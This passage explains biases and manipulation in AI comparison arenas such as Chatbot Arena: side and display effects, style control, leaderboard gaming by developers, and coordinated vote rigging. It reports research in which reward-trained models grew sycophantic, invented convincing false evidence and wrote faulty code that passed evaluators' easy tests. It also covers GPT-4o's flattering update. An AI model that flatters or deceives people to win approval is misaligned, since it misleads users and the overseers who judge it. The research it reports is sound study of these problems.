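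Suppose that voters choose the left-hand output 60% of the time when two outputs are equally good, and that without this habit A would beat B 64% of the time, a lead of 100 points. If A is always on the left, it wins 73% of the time and appears to lead by 170 points. If the arena chooses the sides at random, A wins 73% of its battles on the left and 54% on the right, which averages to 63.5%, a lead of 96 points.

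Randomising the sides therefore removes nearly all the error when voters only mildly favour one side. A preference as strong as the one on Copilot Arena can shrink a model's measured lead much more. An operator who records which side each output appeared on can correct this by adding a constant for the left-hand side to the Bradley–Terry fit.

Speed seems to matter less than how an answer appears on the screen. The best evidence comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which draws on a nearly ideal experiment at compar:IA, the French government's arena. From March 2026, when a visitor opened with a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether the visitor would watch the model write a new answer or see the stored one appear almost at once.

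The researchers found 265 texts that had appeared gradually to some voters and all at once to others. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. That is a gap of about 200 rating points, far larger than any effect measured for length. Voters also called the text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

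The arena's designers had expected faster answers to do better. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the opposite happened. People may value an answer more if they can see the work going into it, or they may find text easier to follow as it unfolds. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but either would help explain why voters gave reasons unrelated to how the answers were displayed. They may not have realised that the display had influenced them.

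Once both answers had started to appear on the screen, extra waiting made no detectable difference to the vote. In 324,029 conversations, busy servers delayed some answers but not others of the same length from the same model. The results rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points per doubling of the wait. But each doubling of the wait in the first exchange made visitors 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question. Votes can't capture this effect when both answers are slow.

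An arena that reuses stored answers to save money should therefore replay them at the speed of new ones. It is less clear how far the result applies to web pages and games, because nobody has run the same experiment on them. Watching a page take shape may also make it seem better.

### Which influences can randomisation remove?

Random assignment works when the operator controls the influence and can apply it equally to every model.

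| Influence | Does randomisation stop it favouring a model? | What else the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right position | Yes, on average | Add the side to the fit |
| Instant or gradual display | Yes, if every model has the same chance of each | Display both answers in the same way |
| A model's own speed | No | Hold back the faster answer |
| Length, formatting and tone | No | Adjust the ratings statistically |
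| Flattery and irrelevant citations | No | Have someone check the facts and sources |

The last two rows describe properties of the answers themselves. If a model always writes long answers, they will be long on either side of the screen. An experimenter could still randomise these features by rewriting answers, for example by showing half of the voters a numbered list and the other half the same sentences as a paragraph. That would measure the effect of lists directly, but votes on a rewritten answer shouldn't count towards the model's rating, because the answer is no longer exactly what the model produced.

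### How style control works

Style control estimates what the ratings would be if both answers in every pair had the same length and formatting. LMSYS introduced it on Chatbot Arena in August 2024, initially adjusting for length, headings, bold text and lists.

For each battle, the analyst first measures how much the two answers differ in each feature. For length, the measure is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

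Dividing the difference between two answers by their total measures it relative to their size. A gap of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) becomes 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. The analyst then puts all the features on a common scale so that their effects can be compared.

Next, the analyst adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

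ln(odds that A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, each z is the difference in one feature, and each γ is that feature's coefficient. The computer estimates all the strengths and coefficients together. The style-controlled ranking then uses only the strengths.

The fit can separate length from strength because a model's answers vary in length. Suppose A usually writes more than B but sometimes writes less. If A beats B more often when A's answer is longer, the fit attributes that difference to length. It combines this evidence across all models, so even a model that nearly always writes long answers gets an adjustment, based mostly on how length affected other models' battles.

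Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A leads by 100 points, and a length coefficient of 0.249 accounts for about 43 of them. That leaves a style-controlled lead of 57 points, which corresponds to a 58% win rate between answers of equal length.

LMSYS ran the fit with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
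|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

When the fit left out length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so that coefficient included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of some other feature of long answers that nobody measured.

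The adjustment changed some models' ranks a great deal:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models shared sixth place in the ordinary ranking but ended up as many as 14 places apart after the adjustment for length and formatting. On hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to joint first and Grok-2 mini from fifth to 13th. Length has the largest coefficient, and LMSYS described it as the dominant factor. But adjusting for formatting alone moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone, probably because their formatting differed more from their rivals' than their length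 did.

In April 2025, LMArena added emojis and the five tones to the features covered by style control. Grok-3 fell in the ranking, as did an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control in the method for the company's competing arena.

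### Is good formatting a bias or a merit?

Style control can be unfair to a model because presentation can be part of quality. Someone repairing a bicycle tyre may follow a numbered list more easily than a paragraph. A long answer to a maths question may win because it includes the working. In both cases the better answer deserves its extra votes, but style control attributes some of them to lists or length rather than to the model.

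LMSYS acknowledges that a longer answer can also be a better one, for example when it includes a step-by-step explanation. The statistical fit doesn't measure how good the explanation is, so it can't separate the explanation's value from the appeal of length. LMArena gives the same warning about tone.

Length also affects votes more on some kinds of prompt than on others. In Search Arena, it had less than half as much effect on factual lookups as on prompts overall. Adjusting for length with one coefficient for all prompts would therefore penalize long answers too much on factual lookups and too little on other questions. Fitting a separate coefficient for each kind of prompt would help, but it requires more votes.

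The objection is even stronger for visual work. Someone who asks for an attractive landing page cares mostly about its appearance, so controlling for colour and animation would remove the main reason to prefer one page to another. It would make more sense to adjust for features the operator has reason to think irrelevant, such as the lighting in the viewer that displays a 3D object.

An arena can publish both rankings. The ordinary ranking shows which models people liked, presentation included. The controlled ranking estimates which ones they would have liked if the answers had been equally long and similarly formatted. If a model has the same rank in both, as ChatGPT-4o did, the dispute doesn't affect it. If its ranks differ widely, as Grok-2 mini's did, readers can decide whether presentation matters for their purpose. For example, a developer who will display answers as plain text on a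 small screen has good reason to prefer the controlled ranking.

Publishing both is much better than choosing one, but neither measures accuracy. Style control doesn't remove the votes a model wins by flattering people or citing irrelevant pages. It also can't correct for a confident tone unless somebody measures confidence and adds it to the fit. The experiment with rewritten answers would settle more of the argument. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

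### When the votes train a model

Training on votes can exaggerate their faults, as it did for the robot that only seemed to grasp an object. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a model that used far more headings, bold text and lists after training with a reward model based on English-language preferences. The increase occurred because the reward model had learned its raters' liking for such formatting.

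In *PRISM-X* (2026), personalised fine-tuning lengthened answers in the baseline conversations by about a third, from 879 characters to 1,176, and raised their average sycophancy score from 2.17 to 2.70.

A small bias in votes can lead to a large bias in an AI model's answers. Suppose 55% of voters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief to one that corrects it, and the two kinds of answer are otherwise equally good. A reward model trained on these votes gives the agreeing answers slightly higher scores. Now suppose an AI model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. If it writes eight answers to each prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score, the program will keep an agreeing answer whenever there is at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8⁸, so the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 83%. A 51 to 49 split in the votes would have the same effect, because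 the program keeps the highest-scoring answer however small its lead.

Real reward models are noisier than this, but the mechanism is the one Shapira and colleagues analyse. They prove that gentle training against a reward model increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Stronger training depends more on the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can be enough to increase it.

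They then checked how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so training on preferences can also teach honesty when the reward model favours corrections.

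**Wrong answers that convince people.** In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, then tested it on people. The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and were paid twice as much for a correct judgement.

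After training, evaluators approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

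The researchers found a similar effect in programming. They had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three easy tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available instead of for winning votes. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Some of the trained model's faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. The code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

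The evaluators kept up their effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from training in general.

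The experiment used small models from 2023 and only two kinds of task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, whose developers combine many training signals. The evaluators also judged whether a single answer was correct, rather than choosing the better of two. But the study shows that training with a reward model built from real arena votes can make a model's answers win more approval without making them more accurate. People may then tell the developer that the model has improved when its accuracy has not.

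Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy partly to a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Unlike arena votes, these ratings are of single answers, but both record what pleased someone at the time. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

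Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users. Their feedback, which OpenAI collects through ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, was positive, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts. Because OpenAI had trained the update partly on what users liked, asking users whether they liked it was a poor way to find out what was wrong with it.

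OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and can block a release over its testers' concerns, even when users respond well. Its account is an early explanation by the company responsible and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data.

Developers can also correct the votes before training a model on them. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's votes against refusals often favoured toxic answers. They relabelled the harmful examples and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its safety score on a standard test rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. This method requires someone to have already found the bias and to judge which of the voters' preferences to overrule.

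To reduce flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply it, a developer has to reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which can't be determined from the votes.

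## Can developers or voters distort the ranking?

A model can win votes through length or flattery without anyone trying to cheat, but some developers and voters have reason to try because a high rank is valuable. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's scores. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best, or tune one for the arena's voters. Voters can band together to promote a favourite. The operator can also distort the ranking, even unintentionally, through its rules about which models appear and how often.

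### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined

The most detailed criticism of Chatbot Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, led the study with colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. They started investigating in late 2024, when Aya Expanse, an open Cohere model, seemed to be getting fewer battles than its rivals. After asking the organisers why, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

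The researchers combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also had 197,000 prompts the site had sent to Cohere's models and 5,800 battles they collected from the site themselves in early 2025. Only the 5,800 battles could reveal other developers' private versions, because LMArena leaves such versions out of the data it publishes. The researchers had to estimate who had made each anonymous model, and they acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong.

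### Testing many versions and publishing one

Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Meta was about to launch its Llama 4 models, so counts from these months probably exaggerate how much more it tests than other developers do.

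The researchers suspect that the practice of testing several models at once is older. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and a newer Gemini took it back the next day. A company can't develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several already, though the dates don't show how many.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* calls this an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said large companies submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

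Each side is partly right about the policy. In the 2024 version, LMSYS told developers that they could test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw it. LMSYS didn't mention testing several versions at once, which helps a developer choose the best one. A small lab that read the policy could easily have assumed that it could test only one.

### How much luck adds to the best score

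If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score, its rating will be too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, and the version with the highest score tends to be one that got lucky.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. With about 1,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, each rating has a standard error of 11 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the published score is on average about 1.54 × 11 = 17 points too high.

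New votes correct this, because luck in the first 1,000 votes doesn't carry over to the next 1,000. If the arena adds 1,000 new votes to the old ones, the old votes make up half of the total and the expected error falls by half. With 9,000 new votes, it falls by nine tenths. If the arena counts only the new votes, the expected error is zero, though the rating is less precise until enough of them arrive.

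| Equally good versions tested | Expected error in the best score | After 1,000 fresh votes | After 9,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 17 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 11 points | 2 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 12 points | 2 points |

In March 2025, Cohere entered two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them, even though a 17-point lead means winning only about 52 battles in 100. LMArena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two such scores still benefits from that noise.

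The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. Its own simulation, based on real arena votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives a similar figure, about 14 points, if each version has 3,000 votes.

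LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes a lucky version from a better one. Real versions of a model differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 11. The best measured score will be about 35 points above the average version's true rating. About 27 of those points reflect real quality and will remain after fresh votes, while the other 8 are luck and will disappear.

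LMArena considers the 27 points a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the ranking can be unfair if one company tests ten versions and an equally capable rival tests one. Each company's rating would be accurate for the version it released, yet the first company would rank higher because it had used the arena's voters to choose which version to release. That version's advantage would also be limited to qualities those voters like.

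In its second test, Cohere entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which it considered good enough to release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. A 38-point gap is somewhat more than chance would usually produce with this many votes, so voters probably preferred one of them. This suggests how large these real differences can be, but two versions of one model are too few to estimate how much a typical developer gains.

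### Who gets the battles and the data?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found large differences in how often models appeared. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 22% for a model from xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for Reka.

More battles make a model's rating more precise and give its developer more data, though they don't by themselves raise the rating. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the arena sends to it, while a developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Adding private versions also gives a developer more prompts. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one version on the site and 19.4% with three.

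The researchers estimate that Google received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models by leaving out families such as Llama and Gemma, and put open models' share of battles at 40.9%. But the study's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as open.

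LMArena gave a different reason for the unequal sampling. It said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and the largest companies happened to have many of them. This is a sensible way to keep volunteers coming back, but it also gives companies already at the top more free data, which can help them stay there.

Of the 243 models in the study, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's public code listed only 47 as retired. The researchers say the organisers hadn't told the developers about this. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones had been officially retired or become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is fairly modest, and the lack of notice is a more serious problem.

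Removing a model can distort other models' ratings when the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles were mostly about the first task and later ones mostly about the second. Because D retired halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided most of the battles on the task where D was stronger. As a result, B ranked too high and D too low.

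A second simulation, with seven models, showed that rankings can also go wrong when too few battles link one group of models to another. The researchers invented the win rates in both simulations, so the results show how retiring models could distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted Chatbot Arena's. The mix of prompts on the real site did change, with Russian prompts rising from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

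### Does training on arena data raise a model's score?

Past prompts are useful for training partly because visitors repeat them. In an average month between November 2024 and April 2025, about 20% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December appeared again word for word in January. A developer with a large sample of last month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the prompts that will be used to test its models this month.

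To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying how much of it came from arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

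| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, a widely repeated figure from the study. LMArena pointed out that no humans voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, and GPT-4o might rate a model trained specifically on arena data more highly than people would.

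*The Leaderboard Illusion* interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the arena's peculiarities instead of improving in general. That is possible, but a knowledge test can't settle the question, because a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. A better test would use conversations from outside the arena, judged by people who don't vote there.

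According to The Decoder, LMArena said it would be good if testing and data helped developers match the preferences of millions of people. Whether that is right depends on how well arena votes represent those people and their needs.

### Which rules have changed?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five main recommendations. Arena had fully adopted one of them by October 2026, judging by its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

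| Recommendation | Adopted? | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | No | Only the developer sees the results for an unreleased model, and it can withdraw the model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No | Arena may retire a model if, for example, there is a newer one in the same series |
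| Choose pairs in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Partly | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes | Arena keeps a public list |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* dates the list of retired models to June 2025. It also stated openly for the first time that all developers could test several versions. Knowing about this option was therefore no longer an advantage, but a company with 27 versions to test still benefits more than a lab with one.

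LMArena also changed how it reports scores from private testing. It first promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if more than ten versions had been in testing at the same time. It now marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", however many versions were tested. The policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the score still includes the earlier votes and therefore some of the luck in them.

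Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can no longer stop the test or hide the score. Unreleased models can still appear in up to 80% of battles, because Arena requires only 20% to be between two public models.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta promoted the Maverick model partly by citing an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the downloadable version was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one.

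LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could see what voters had been choosing. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the arena, where, according to AI News, it performed worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

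Meta had partly disclosed the difference by putting "Experimental" in the model's name and mentioning the chat version in its announcement. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, but that the leaderboard gave no warning that the score didn't apply to the free model. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and promised to update its rules.

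The experimental version's high score was misleading because readers applied it to a different model, the downloadable version. Fresh votes wouldn't have solved this problem, since voters really did like the experimental version and its score wasn't mainly luck. Style control would have reduced its lead, but it couldn't have been used to predict how the downloadable version would perform.

Arena now requires developers who want a leaderboard score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. They must also commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks, and must keep it available for at least 30 days. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

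A developer can also change a model's style without altering the model, by giving it a different system prompt. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose the system prompt for a public model during testing. The October version omits that permission.

### What happens when voters coordinate?

Supporters of a model can try to raise its rank by voting for it regardless of quality. Arenas protect against this mainly by hiding the models' names, because people who don't know which answer came from their favourite can't consistently vote for it.

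Suppose a model has 10,000 votes and has won exactly half of its battles against evenly matched opponents. If dishonest voters vote in 1,000 more of its battles but can't recognise its answers, they will choose it about half the time and its expected rating won't change. If they can always recognise it, they add 1,000 wins, which raises its win rate to 54.5% and its rating by about 32 points. A newer model with only 1,000 votes would gain as much from 100 dishonest votes, so the arena's large vote total does little to protect the ratings of new entries.

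For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's developers to test how easily voters could identify the anonymous models. They could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. In an offline copy of the arena without its usual defences, roughly a thousand votes were enough to change the leaderboard.

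A second study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), used 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that even fewer new votes, numbering in the hundreds, could improve a model's rank. Both studies used simulations to avoid corrupting the real ranking, so they show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that anyone has done it on the live site.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. While working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues, its developers began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which checks that a user is human. The researchers concluded that the defences together make an attack substantially more expensive. *Improving Your Model Ranking* tested several defences and concluded that arenas still need stronger ones.

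These conclusions are compatible, because a defence that raises the cost of an attack will deter a casual fan but perhaps not a company that expects a higher rank to bring in investment. A developer may also know more than an ordinary voter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that telling developers when a test begins, and under which codename, could make manipulation easier. It didn't investigate whether this had happened, and outsiders would struggle to find out because LMArena removes suspicious votes before it publishes the data.

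### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can also be fragile when every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one set of Chatbot Arena votes, it was two, or 0.003% of the total.

Testing every pair of votes would take far too long, and testing every larger group would be impossible. The researchers instead estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, using a formula that avoids refitting the ranking each time. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking in full. If the order changed, this proved that those few votes mattered. An unchanged order didn't rule out that some other small group could change it. On about 50,000 votes, the check took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

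The result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose model A has beaten model B in 5,001 of 10,001 battles. Removing two of A's wins puts B ahead, but A's one-win lead was never good evidence that it was the better model. The confidence intervals would overlap almost completely. The researchers also chose the two most influential votes deliberately, and removing two at random would rarely have the same effect. They found that rankings were more fragile when the scores were close.

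Still, companies advertise first place, and few readers check the intervals. The finding also shows why coordinated voting can matter at the top of the list. When two models are practically tied, a handful of dishonest votes can decide which one ranks first, although moving a model up many places may take a thousand.

The researchers found that most of the arenas they tested were similarly fragile. Rankings from MT-bench, a fixed set of questions judged by experts, were notably more stable, which the researchers attribute to the expert judges and carefully written prompts. Rankings from AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings from people. The method also identifies the decisive votes, so an operator can inspect them before announcing a new leader. In the cases the researchers examined, the two answers tended to be similar, which suggests that these votes were close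 calls rather than obvious mistakes.

### Customers in the ranking

When the arena was a university project, LMSYS said it ran only on donated money and computing credits, with "no strings attached". The arena now sells evaluations to customers including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*.

Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes the revenue to the paid evaluation service. Losing one large customer could therefore cost Arena a lot of money, and a customer is more likely to be happy with a good rank than a bad one.

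Arena could favour a customer without changing any votes. Its staff decide which votes look suspicious, when to retire a model, how to adjust the sampling and how many private versions the site has room for. Each decision can help one company more than another, and staff may favour a customer without intending to. A paid evaluation could also give a company more feedback before release than a rival gets for free.

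Arena's founders say that neutrality is built into their method, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The company publishes its ranking code, its testing policy and a log of changes to its methods. Anyone with the code and the votes can check that Arena calculated the ratings correctly, and the log makes it harder for Arena to quietly change a formula when a customer's model is doing badly.

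Outsiders can check a rating only if they have the votes behind it. In mid-2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes used for the public leaderboard from 1 July. In its October 2026 policy, the company promises only "portions" of the data, though it still says anyone can audit the leaderboard. Even if Arena published every vote it counted, outsiders couldn't see which votes it had excluded, or why.

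*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that large developers had more private tests and more data. It appeared before Arena began selling evaluations, so customers' payments can't explain those advantages. The policy doesn't require Arena to disclose how many private versions each developer tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether paying customers now get more private tests than everyone else.
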